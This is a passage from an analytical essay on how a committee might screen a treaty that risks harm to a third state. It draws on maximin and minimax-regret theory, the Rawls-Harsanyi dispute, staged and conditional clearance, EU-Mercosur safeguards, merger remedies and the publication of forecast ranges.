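Gilboa and Schmeidler's defence of worst-case reasoning starts from Ellsberg's point that people prefer known odds to unknown ones. In their version of his example, people win $100 if they correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People tend to prefer the first urn whichever colour they name, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this.

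A set of probabilities can explain a preference for the first urn. Suppose someone thinks the chance of drawing black from the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest expected prize from that urn is then $40 for either colour, compared with $50 from the first urn.

Savage's approach includes an independence axiom. If you prefer one bet to another, you must still prefer it after mixing both with the same third bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third bet is a sure outcome. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone who is indifferent between two bets must find a mixture of them at least as good. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name for the second urn has a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is a reason to prefer the mixture to either bet.

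They also assume that preferences are complete, consistent and continuous, and that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. They prove that people obey all these axioms exactly when they choose as if ranking options by their lowest expected value over some set of probabilities.

The argument for hedging also applies to deals. Suppose a hostile government has enough troops to attack either C or another state, E, but not both. Deal D exposes C to an attack with probability p, and a second deal with the same stakes exposes E with probability 0.45 − p. Each deal alone has a worst expected value of −6. Together they bring a gain of 20 and an expected harm of 40 × 0.45 = 18, so their joint expected value is +2 at every p. The range-based worst-case rule therefore blocks both deals if the committee considers them separately but clears them as a pair. A committee that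 uses this rule should check whether a deal's risks offset those of another before blocking either.

The theorem does not require a committee to block D, because its set of probabilities describes a person's choices and need not match the forecasters' range. A committee that acted as if the probability lay between 0.05 and 0.24 would obey every axiom and clear D. So would one that used the single value of 0.15, since the set can contain just one probability. The axioms allow a committee to be cautious and consistent, but they do not determine how cautious it should be.

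### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known dispute over the worst-case rule concerns justice. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their position in it. He argued that they should use maximin and choose principles that protect whoever ends up worst off.

Rawls did not recommend the rule for ordinary decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions that he thought made it rational: probabilities are unreliable, the cautious choice guarantees enough that people care little about gaining more, and the other choices have unacceptable possible results. These closely resemble the conditions Gardiner set for precaution. Rawls later gave the condition about probabilities only a minor role. Deal D fails the second condition here too.

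In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi rejects maximin altogether. He imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job, however small the risk and however good the Chicago job. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. His basic objection is that a decision should not depend entirely on a very unlikely event.

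This objection rules out Wald's original rule as a routine screen, because the rule would reject any deal whose possible loss exceeded its gain by even one unit, even if the risk were one in a million. The objection is much weaker against the range-based version, which clears D once forecasters can establish that the probability is below 0.25.

Harsanyi also argues that every choice implies a view of the probabilities. He says that a person who follows maximin is in effect giving the worst case a probability of one or nearly one, and is responsible for that estimate if it is foolish.

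His translation can fail when there are more than two options. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which the minimax choice is a middling option that never does very badly. For every set of probabilities, one of the two other options has a lower expected cost, so no estimate of the probabilities, however extreme, could justify the choice. This makes the rule harder to defend on Harsanyi's terms.

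Harsanyi's deeper claim is that anyone who accepts a few compelling postulates must act as if maximising expected utility. Two that he quotes are that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and that a better prize at the same odds must be an improvement. The range-based worst-case rule satisfies both. The disagreement is over the more technical postulates, which Harsanyi calls equally compelling. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken one of these, the independence axiom. Whether a committee should accept their rule therefore depends largely on whether it thinks hedging against unknown odds is reasonable.

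Rawls's defenders reply that examples like the Chicago job are irrelevant because people choose basic principles once, for life, with no chance to renegotiate. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares maximin in that situation to buying insurance, which a person can do without being unusually timid. It also discusses a lottery Rawls used, in which one ticket pays either nothing or a large number n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 100, maximin requires choosing the second ticket to secure a hundredth of a unit, which is absurd unless the holder needs that hundredth to stay alive.

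A treaty committee falls between these two cases. It screens many deals, which favours using expected values, but C may face only one such decision, and a good average across the committee's deals would not undo an invasion of C.

Rawls's approach does not automatically favour C, however. Someone who might turn out to be anyone affected by D could be a citizen of C under attack or a villager in a continuing war. If the two positions are equally bad, maximin gives no reason to protect one rather than the other. Harsanyi would have the same person assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the option with the higher average welfare, so the number of people in each position would matter.

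In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that philosophers often mistake the dispute for a technical disagreement over decision theory. In his view, Rawls's model reflects ideals of autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's reflects an impersonal concern for everyone's total well-being. If he is right, a better forecast of the risk to C could change the verdict on D without settling which rule the committee should use.

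## Clearing a deal in part, in stages or on conditions

Each verdict so far has either cleared deal D or blocked it. Under minimax regret, clearing D could turn out 6 units worse than the best choice, and blocking it 8 units worse. A screener who can clear part of the deal, or clear it for a limited time, can often do better than either.

### The share that minimises regret

Suppose the screener can clear any share δ of D, and that the gain and the possible harm are both proportional to δ. If the probability of harm is 0.40, the whole deal would lose 6 units, so clearing δ loses 6δ. If the probability is 0.05, the whole deal would gain 8 units, so clearing only δ forgoes 8(1 − δ). Probabilities between these two produce smaller regrets.

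Raising δ increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

6δ = 8(1 − δ), which gives δ = 8/14 = 4/7.

| Share of D cleared | Regret at 0.05 | Regret at 0.40 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| One half | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Four sevenths | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Two thirds | 2.7 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The screener doesn't need to clear exactly the best share, since any share from one half to two thirds keeps the largest regret at 4 or less. Partial clearance is also less sensitive to small changes in the forecast. If the top of the range rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the all-or-nothing rule switches from clearing D to blocking it, but the best share only falls from 57% to 44%.

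Other rules do not split the deal. On the point forecast, a share of D is worth 4δ, so an expected-harm test clears the whole deal. The range-based worst-case rule clears none of it, because any share could lose 6δ.

The idea comes from Manski's work on medicine and social policy. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, Manski (2009) argued that a planner who does not know which of two treatments is better may want to give different treatments to people who look identical. His *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, from the same year, illustrates this with an invented disease that kills everyone left untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for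 either policy.

His general formula covers a choice between a familiar policy worth W and a new one worth anything from L to U. The share that should get the new policy is (U − W)/(U − L). For D, W is 0, L is −6 and U is 8, so the share is again 8/14.

The blog Healthcare Economist objected to Manski's plan for approving drugs in part, arguing that it is hard to justify limiting the sale of a drug that helps people, or selling any amount of one that may be harmful. This assumes that the regulator knows which kind of drug it has. But partial clearance would still be hard to defend politically, because after an attack on C, few people would give a committee credit for having cleared only four sevenths of D.

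### Deals that do not divide

Trade deals are fairly easy to divide. The EU offers lower tariffs on South American beef only up to a quota of 99,000 tonnes, according to Petrov's *EU-Mercosur Trade Deal and Its 99,000-Tonne Beef Quota* (2026). The EU and Mercosur have also divided their agreement by subject. The trade part already applies, but all 27 EU members must ratify the wider political agreement, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026).

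A border settlement is different, because settling only half the border may leave the whole dispute unresolved. A ceasefire on half a front could let both armies move to the other half. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, accepts that large fixed costs or moral objections to splitting can rule out a partial policy.

Even when a deal can be divided, the harm may not shrink in proportion. Suppose half of D would free enough troops to attack C with full force. Half the deal would then bring a gain of only 5 units but carry the full risk. At a probability of 0.40, it would be worth 5 − 16 = −11, worse than the −6 for the whole deal. But if half the troops were too few to attack anyone, half the deal would bring the 5 units without that risk. A forecast for the whole deal does not show which case applies, so the screener needs a separate forecast for each size of deal.

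For a deal that cannot be divided, the screener could draw lots and clear it with probability 4/7. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that randomising reduces the largest regret in the same way, if regret is averaged over the draw. The draw would still end in full clearance or a full block. A government would also be unlikely to accept a lottery over a war.

A committee with seven deals like D could instead clear four of them. The parties to the other three would complain that it had treated identical cases differently. Manski replies that democracies sometimes accept this when everyone faces the same odds, as in random tax audits and military draft lotteries. He concedes that they usually insist on treating everyone the same.

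### Waiting and starting small

Waiting can also be valuable, even to a screener who cares only about expected results. The classic source is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Clearing a forest can't be undone, so a developer who waits can still preserve it if valuable species are discovered there. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term in its title as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay gains nothing if no new information will arrive.

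Suppose D's gain and its risk both arrive evenly over five years, and the screener thinks probabilities of 0.05 and 0.40 are equally likely. Signing D permanently is worth +8 units at the lower probability and −6 at the higher, an average of +1. Now suppose the screener will learn the true probability within a year. If it waits a year, it will sign D only if the probability is 0.05, and gain four fifths of the 8 units, or 6.4. Otherwise it will block D and get 0. Waiting is therefore worth 3.2 units on average, 2.2 more than signing permanently now.

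The result is different if many people will die during that year. Suppose a major offensive is coming, so that 7 of D's 10 units of gain would come from peace in the first year:

| Plan | Average value, gain spread evenly | Average value, 7 units of gain in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Sign all of D permanently | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Try a quarter of D for a year, then decide | 3.25 | 2.0 |
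| Sign all of D, with a right to cancel after a year | 3.4 | 5.9 |

With the offensive coming, waiting is worse than signing permanently. Starting with a quarter of the deal is better than both, because it saves some lives at once and limits the damage if the deal proves dangerous. The last plan does best, but only if cancelling ends the danger to C. If the freed army will not return to its old positions, the right to cancel is worth much less.

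Irreversibility does not always favour delay, because deaths are as irreversible as the loss of a forest. The OECD notes the same problem with climate policy, where waiting can avoid unrecoverable spending but also allows more warming. Estimates of option value in real decisions are rare. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

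The example also assumes that the evidence will arrive whether or not the parties sign. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) separate this case from one in which people learn only by acting, as when a company must drill to find out whether there is oil. In their model, the value of waiting always leads to all-or-nothing choices, while the value of testing often leads to partial development.

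Testing probably matters more for D. If the screener can learn only from the deal itself whether the army will turn on C, they learn nothing by waiting a year. With the gain spread evenly, waiting would then be worth 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit from signing immediately.

### What a trial can reveal

The screener may learn less from a single trial than is assumed in the table. If the risk is constant, the first year will be quiet about 90% of the time when the chance of an attack over five years is 0.40, and about 99% of the time when it is 0.05. A quiet year therefore shifts even odds to only about 52 to 48 in favour of the safer case. Observers would have to look for earlier signs, such as where the freed troops go. A government that planned an attack could also behave well until the trial ended.

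Many trials together are much more informative than one. Blocking thirty deals produces no record of what those deals would have done. If the committee instead gave all thirty a one-year trial, it would expect about three attacks at a five-year probability of 0.40 per deal, and probably none at 0.05. It could then start to estimate how often its warnings are right. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski counts this lost learning as a drawback of favoring existing policies.

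Manski's method, adaptive diversification, recalculates the regret-minimising share as evidence comes in. In his example, students on the existing middle-school curriculum later complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school. Students in a new programme might complete between zero and four years, so the programme starts with (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of students. After a year, 90% of the programme's students have completed their first year of high school, so the average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9 years, and the share rises to 40%. It reaches 100% in the fourth year, when the average turns out to be 3.1. The school district never asks one group of students to accept a worse choice, given what it knows at the time, to benefit later groups.

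In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) suggested letting companies sell limited amounts of a new drug while long trials continue. A treaty committee could similarly permit a fixed number of troop withdrawals for a year and review the results before allowing more.

The review has to be genuine. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, who study conditional drug approval, describe a "leniency" in which the regulator commits to a lower standard for final approval than it would choose later. This can mean approving drugs without persuasive confirmatory trials. Committees may face pressure to be similarly lenient at the end of a trial ceasefire, when ending the deal could restart the war.

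### Expiry dates and automatic triggers

If a clearance has an expiry date, parties that want to continue the deal must ask for renewal. The expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken clearance, but only if the parties can undo what they have done. It can also reduce the gain from the deal. Few companies would build a factory to take advantage of a tariff cut that might last one year, and armies that know when a truce ends may spend its last weeks preparing to fight.

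An automatic trigger suspends the deal, or starts an investigation, when a measurement crosses a threshold. The EU has adopted triggers for farm imports under the Mercosur agreement. For sensitive products such as citrus, the European Commission must investigate if imports rise by 5% on a three-year average while their prices are 5% below the relevant domestic level, according to FreshPlaza's *EU adopts citrus safeguard mechanism under Mercosur trade deal*. The EU can then temporarily suspend the lower tariffs. These investigations must end within four months, but in urgent cases provisional measures can begin within 21 days (Atlasinfo's *Accord UE-Mercosur*).

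The 5% figure came from political bargaining. The Commission had proposed an annual threshold of 10%, as FreshPlaza's *EU Parliament backs safeguard clause for Mercosur imports* reports, and Parliament pushed for 5%. Parliament also wanted investigations of sensitive products to take two months, but the final rules allow four.

Slow changes can escape a trigger like this. Suppose the rule compares each year's imports with the average of the previous three years. Imports that grow by 2% a year are always about 4% above that average, so they never reach the 5% threshold, even though they grow by 22% in a decade. Other changes can happen too fast for a trigger to help. The last stage of the Afghan government's collapse took ten days, less than half the time the EU allows for urgent measures. Any trigger for suspending a ceasefire would also let armed groups outside the deal halt the ceasefire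 by staging an attack.

The agreement has applied provisionally since 1 May 2026, so there has been little time to see how well the safeguards work. Mercosur's exports to the EU grew by 27% in the first months, according to MercoPress' *Mercosur voices concern over EU restrictive trade measures* (2026). That figure covers all goods, so it doesn't show whether any sensitive product has reached its threshold. The South American members have not yet agreed how to divide the export quotas among themselves.

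The EU has also restricted trade by other means, and since 3 September has excluded Brazil from the countries allowed to send it meat and other animal products, citing a lack of guarantees about the use of antimicrobials. In December the Mercosur presidents complained about European trade restrictions without naming any. When one party can decide alone when to restrict trade, the other may suspect protectionism even if the concern is genuine.

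The whole agreement could be in doubt for some time. In January the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice to review it, and the court's opinion may not come until early 2028. By then, exporters will have spent well over a year adapting to the new tariffs, which would make the agreement harder to reverse.

These safeguards protect European farmers, whose governments helped to negotiate the deal. Rising imports and falling prices are poor measures of how much forest the agreement has destroyed. A trigger meant to protect outsiders would have to measure the harm to them, such as forest loss beyond the amount forecast to occur without the deal. That forecast could be disputed like any other no-deal baseline.

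### Compensation

The EU has also set up a €45 billion reserve to compensate its farmers. A fund for outsiders could both compensate them and change which deals the parties propose. If D's parties had to pay C's full loss of 40 units after an attack, they would expect to gain from signing only if they thought the probability of an attack was below 0.25. They may know their plans much better than the screener does, and liability gives them a reason to act on that knowledge.

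This works only if the parties can pay. If they can never lose more than the 10 units they gain from D, their expected payment is 10p, which is less than 10 unless an attack is certain, so they would sign at almost any level of risk. A richer state could guarantee the rest, but it would need to forecast the risk before agreeing.

C would also have to show that D caused the attack. The parties could reply that it would have happened anyway. A fund that paid without proof might attract claims for every harm that followed the deal. Paying for any attack within five years would avoid the dispute over cause, but the fund would sometimes pay for attacks that D did not cause.

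### How well conditions work in merger control

Competition authorities have long cleared mergers on conditions, which they call remedies, and have checked some of the results. A structural remedy changes the business, usually by making the firms sell part of it to a competitor. A behavioural remedy regulates what the merged firm does, for example by capping its prices.

The US Federal Trade Commission examined 50 merger orders from 2006 to 2012 in detail, counting a remedy as a success if it maintained or restored competition. The FTC (2017), which was assessing its own remedies, found that every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, while sales of more limited packages of assets succeeded less often. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *FTC issues report confirming the effectiveness of its own merger remedies* notes that around 20% of the orders in this part of the study failed. It adds that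 the study period excluded two later cases, involving Hertz and Albertsons, in which the buyers of the divested assets went bankrupt within a year.

Britain's experience with complicated remedies is less encouraging. The CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations* (2023), which draws on 23 case studies, found that carving assets out of a larger business was riskier than selling a business that already stood on its own. Backup remedies, meant for use if the first one failed, gave limited protection. The remedy for the 2015 dairy merger of Müller and Dairy Crest depended on whether a buyer with little experience of the industry could keep its costs down in a difficult market. The buyer left the market and the remedy failed. The CMA deliberately chose many unusual cases, so its sample cannot show how often remedies fail in general.

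The CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations 2019* concluded that structural remedies were generally better than behavioural ones. It also noted that consumers bear the risk of a remedy failing, much as C would bear the risk of a condition on D failing. In December 2025 the CMA dropped its presumption in favour of structural remedies, according to Osborne Clarke's *The UK CMA updates its merger remedies guidance* (2026). Circumstances that favour behavioural remedies include stable markets, industries where outsiders can easily detect violations, and cases where the merging firms appoint and pay for a monitoring trustee (Baker McKenzie, *Antitrust authorities open path for more merger remedies*, 2026).

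Destroying the artillery that threatens C is the closest a treaty comes to a structural remedy, while a promise to keep it away from the border is a behavioural one. The period after a war is seldom stable, which is a reason to prefer destroying the artillery if the parties will agree to it. Merger remedies are only a rough guide, though, because a court can enforce them and usually nobody can force a state to keep its promises.

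Conditions can be worthwhile even if they sometimes fail. The observers proposed earlier for C's border cost 2 units and save C an expected 3. If they had an 80% chance of working, they would save an expected 2.4 units, still more than they cost. Below a two-in-three chance, they would cost more than they would be expected to save.

### Outside monitors in peace agreements

The most relevant evidence on monitoring is Joshi's finding that closer foreign involvement helped Colombia's government keep its commitments under the 2016 peace accord. Stowe describes two ways this works. Foreign partners bring money and expertise to the parts of an agreement most at risk, and their presence makes it more embarrassing for leaders to break their promises. Iván Duque won the presidency in 2018 by campaigning against the accord, but more than 30 international actors supported it, and according to Joshi,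 their involvement meant he could not abandon it.

Results from one country cannot show how well this would work elsewhere. Partners may also choose to help with commitments that a government is already willing to keep, which would make their help look more effective than it is. Joshi is associate director of the project that monitors the accord, so he has unusually good data but also a stake in finding monitoring valuable.

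A count of fulfilled commitments can also miss harm to outsiders. If D contains no promise about C, the parties could carry out every clause while the freed army gathers on C's border. Joshi advises negotiators to bring partners in before signing and have them start work as soon as implementation begins. The screener could require a limit on troops near C in D's text, name the monitor before the parties sign, and give C a direct way to report violations.

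## Publishing the forecast range instead of issuing a verdict

A condition protects C only if the two states accept it, and many screeners cannot force them to. A mediator can only advise, and some treaty committees can examine a deal but not forbid it. These screeners can still follow a disclosure rule, under which they publish the forecast range of effects on C for every deal, with the assumptions behind it, and leave others to decide whether the deal goes ahead.

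The timing of publication determines who can respond. Before the text is final, the negotiators can still change it. Between signature and ratification, a legislature can reject the deal or attach reservations, and C can seek guarantees from an ally. Once the deal is in force, C can do little except prepare.

### A disclosure for deal D

The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool*, a checklist for research meant to inform policy, suggests that authors set out what they know, what they don't know and what further research could find out. They could also explain how people can stay on the safe side in the meantime, and warn that the advice may change. For deal D, with some invented details, that might look like this:

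| Item | Entry for deal D |
|---|---|
| Gain | 10 units compared with no deal |
| Expected harm to C | 6 units on the best estimate, with a range of 2 to 16 |
| Possible loss | 40 units if C comes under attack, at a probability of 0.05 to 0.40 |
| Assumptions at the low end | The ceasefire will probably collapse before it frees an army, and the government has little interest in C. Each of the three steps to an attack has a probability of 0.37. |
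| Assumptions at the high end | The ceasefire will probably hold, and the government has a grievance against C. Each step has a probability of 0.74. |
| No-deal baseline | C stays safe while the war goes on. Nobody has studied whether the fighting could spill over. |
| Dissent | Two of the seven forecasters put the probability above the break-even value of 0.25. |
| Precautions | Observers on C's border would cost 2 units and might halve the risk. |
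| Next revision | Three months after signing, when observers know where the freed troops have gone |

Publishing the forecast range lets a reader who disagrees see which assumption to dispute, which a bare verdict of "clear" or "block" would not. Suppose C's intelligence service thinks the army is too exhausted to move and puts the second step at 0.2. With the other two steps at 0.53 each, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.06 and the expected harm to 2.2 units. Someone who thinks the war could spread to C would challenge the baseline instead.

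### Incredible certitude

Manski, whose regret-based methods the screener could use to split a deal, is also a leading advocate of publishing ranges. He calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude", and he lists six practices that contribute to it. Analysts produce duelling certitudes when they make contradictory predictions from different assumptions, for example if the parties' experts announced a probability of 0.05 and C's experts announced 0.40. A conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept but that may be false. Some analysts conflate science and advocacy by choosing assumptions to support a conclusion they have already reached. Wishful extrapolation applies a finding where it may not hold, such as using the record of civil-war ceasefires to predict a deal between two states. The other two practices are errors of logic and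 exaggerated or premature media reporting.

Manski blames incentives for much of this. Scientists reward one another for strong, novel findings, and the public rewards them for simple analyses that lead to a clear recommendation. He thinks more people can agree on a range because it requires weaker assumptions. The parties and C might accept that the probability of an attack is between 0.05 and 0.40, even if they could never agree on a single number.

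Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, finds duelling certitudes in two American reports from 2025. In July the Department of Energy released a report by five scientists known as contrarians, who argued that very aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. In September the National Academies released a report by sixteen researchers, who concluded that emissions threaten health and welfare and cited no contrarian research. Manski mainly objects that neither report quantified both the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it, so neither could show which policy was better.

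That is a fair criticism of both reports as guides to policy. But the National Academies had asked their committee a yes-or-no question about danger, which it could answer without estimating costs. Also, when two reports contradict each other, one may be better supported than the other. A treaty committee therefore needs a standard of evidence for the numbers it includes in its range. If it included every number that somebody is willing to defend, the parties could extend one end of the range and C the other.

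### Trust in ranges

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence explaining that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale:

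| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant, but across the four experiments combined, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number. The vague sentence reduced trust considerably more. In another test, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment, and adding a range had no detectable effect on trust.

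Those numbers described the present or the past, whereas D's forecast is about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 2,309 people in Britain either a current figure for daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some people also saw its range of 371 to 1,081. Showing a range had no significant effect on trust in the numbers or their source, for either the current figure or the forecast.

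These averages conceal some disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that across several studies 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. The second group might be larger when the forecast concerns an unpopular peace deal.

A range can also protect a forecaster's reputation after a bad miss. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) had 1,600 people in Britain predict inflation after seeing a central bank's forecast. Some saw a single line, and others saw a fan chart, which shades the range of likely outcomes around the line. At first, the predictions of people who saw only the line were about 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast. After the most damaging misses, when inflation came in far too high, the predictions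 of people who saw the fan chart were about 0.25 points closer.

The advantage was no longer statistically significant after the bank issued a new forecast. Still, a committee that had published only "0.15" would probably find it harder to explain an attack on C than one that had published "0.05 to 0.40".

### What readers do with a range

People may trust a range without taking much notice of its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people did not see the figure as significantly more or less certain. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments in which policymakers, practitioners and researchers were relatively insensitive to the confidence intervals around study results, and changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad. Officials like these might treat D like a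 deal with a range of 0.14 to 0.16, which would pass easily.

*Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* reports that officials preferred graphs and short policy briefs to statistical intervals, which they often struggled to apply in real time. The disclosure should therefore explain that D's break-even probability lies inside the range, so the evidence cannot establish whether the deal would do more good than harm.

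How the forecast range is presented can also affect the decision. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) asked people to imagine working for the Red Cross in Peru. Participants could spend $1,000 on blankets for alpacas or risk losing $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing that night, so sending blankets was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 0.20. When a chart showed only the outer bounds of several forecasts, the average participant gave the worst forecast a weight of 0.77 and the best one 0.23.

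A reader who applied those weights to D would value it at 8 − 14 × 0.77, or about −2.8 units, and reject it. But the participants favoured sending blankets only once the chance of freezing reached about 0.31, roughly one and a half times the correct threshold, so in this respect they were less cautious. Readers who made the same error about D would reject it only above a probability of about 0.39. The 0.77 weighting gives 0.32, so they would clear it. The experiment is good evidence that people lean towards the worst forecast, but it doesn't show that ranges make them too cautious overall.

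In a second experiment, charts showed 20 forecasts, with 19 bunched together. When the outlier predicted the coldest night, its weight fell to 0.36, which would make D worth about +3 units. Publishing the forecast therefore does not make the committee neutral, because drawing every forecaster's estimate may lead readers to dismiss a lone warning, while drawing only the bounds may lead them to concentrate on it.

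### American environmental reviews

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has worked as a disclosure rule for more than half a century. Before the federal government builds, funds or approves certain infrastructure projects, an agency must study their significant environmental effects and identify feasible alternatives that would reduce the harm, according to an opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. The agency can still approve a project after finding that it would harm the environment.

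But opponents who think the study is incomplete can sue, and a court that agrees can overturn the approval. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that some lower courts had turned a duty to study into a powerful tool for defeating projects.

The case in the article's title concerned a planned railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had overturned the Surface Transportation Board's approval because the board had not fully examined all the foreseeable effects. On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0. It held that the board did not have to consider the oil drilling and refining at either end of the supply chain (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*), because those projects are separate from the railway in time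 and place (National Agricultural Law Center, *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*). The Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies and called NEPA a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*).

If a treaty committee copied that limit, its disclosure for D could leave out the main danger, an attack on C, because the attack would also be separate from the ceasefire in time and place and would depend on a later decision by a government. The committee could follow the rule exactly and still report an expected harm of zero. A disclosure rule for deals therefore has to cover how other people are likely to respond.

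The opposite risk is that the study never ends. If D's gain of 10 units arrives evenly over five years, D loses 2 units for each year of litigation. A treaty could set a deadline and a fixed list of questions for the study, and let the deal proceed during the review of any complaint from C about a missing answer. C would then lose the power to delay the deal, which is the only real power some opponents of American projects have had.

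### The late assessment of the EU–Mercosur agreement

The European Union commissions sustainability impact assessments of its trade deals, which cover economic, social, human rights and environmental effects. It published the first for the Mercosur agreement in 2009 and began a second in 2017. Negotiators reached agreement in June 2019, before the second was complete. ClientEarth (2020), one of the groups that complained, said only the first of three phases was finished by then, and that the draft final report appeared more than a year later.

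The European Ombudsman (2021), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, ruled that this was maladministration by the European Commission. The negotiators had not taken account of the final assessment or the last round of consultations. No other negotiations had finished without a final report since the EU introduced these assessments. The Commission published the report on 29 March 2021, ten days after the ruling became public, according to Fern's *EU Watchdog points to Commission “maladministration” in Mercosur sustainability debacle* (2021).

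The Commission had promised to publish it before asking for ratification, so the European Parliament and national parliaments would still have it before they voted. But a parliament can do much less with a finished text than a negotiator can with a draft. If a forecast arrived during the talks on deal D, the parties might add observers on C's border, which would raise the net gain from 4 units to 5. After signature, a legislature might have to choose between D without observers and no deal.

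The ruling also shows that a disclosure rule can do little by itself when officials break it. The Ombudsman urged the Commission to finish future assessments in time, but the Mercosur agreement went ahead.

### Outsiders who cannot respond

Publishing the range helps C only if C, or someone on its side, can act on it. A state with an army and allies may be able to do so. The Colombian community leaders whom armed groups killed after the FARC ceasefire would have gained much less from an accurate forecast, because they depended on police and judges whom the government did not send. International law gives such people little help, since its duties to notify and consult mainly concern environmental harm.

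A committee can strengthen the outsiders' position by requiring the parties to answer C's comments in writing before they sign. It could also pay for lawyers, analysts, or modest precautions. But if the parties can ignore the answers and C cannot defend itself, disclosure has the same effect as clearing the deal.

Disclosure can put C in more danger. A detailed account of how an army could reach C's cities would help that army. C might also respond to a frightening forecast by mobilising, which its neighbour could mistake for preparations to attack. The committee should publish the range and the main assumptions but give the military details to C alone.

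### Talks that need secrecy

Negotiators often offer concessions in private that they would have to deny in public. Publishing a forecast based on a draft can reveal what the draft contains, and a party that expects this may refuse to put anything in writing. The committee could instead show C the forecast in confidence during the talks and publish it when the parties sign, with 60 days for comments before the deal takes effect. It could give a dated copy to an independent body so that nobody could rewrite the forecast afterwards.

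Waiting 60 days would lose about 0.3 units of D's gain if the gain arrives evenly, but far more if a major offensive is coming. In that case, the ceasefire could start at once, and the terms that free the army could take effect after the comment period ends.

Confidential disclosure is a weaker safeguard because fewer people can find mistakes in the forecast. It also requires the parties to trust C, which might leak the draft if it would rather see its neighbours keep fighting. If they don't trust C, the committee could tell C the forecast range and the kind of threat but not the terms. C could then prepare but could not suggest a better clause.

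### Ranges wide enough to avoid blame

A forecaster who fears blame for a miss has a reason to publish a range too wide to be wrong. For D, "between 0 and 40 units" is such a range, but it helps nobody. *Fostering trustworthy information* describes both hiding uncertainty and exaggerating it for strategic reasons as irresponsible.

The interval score penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the result, so lower scores are better. The committee asks for a range with a stated chance of containing the result, say 80%. The score is the width of the range plus, if the result falls outside it, a penalty proportional to the distance from the result to the nearer end. For an 80% range, the penalty is 10 times that distance.

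| 80% range | Score if the result is 10 | Score if the result is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 | 2 + 10 × 13 = 132 |
| 2 to 16 | 14 | 14 + 10 × 4 = 54 |
| 0 to 40 | 40 | 40 |

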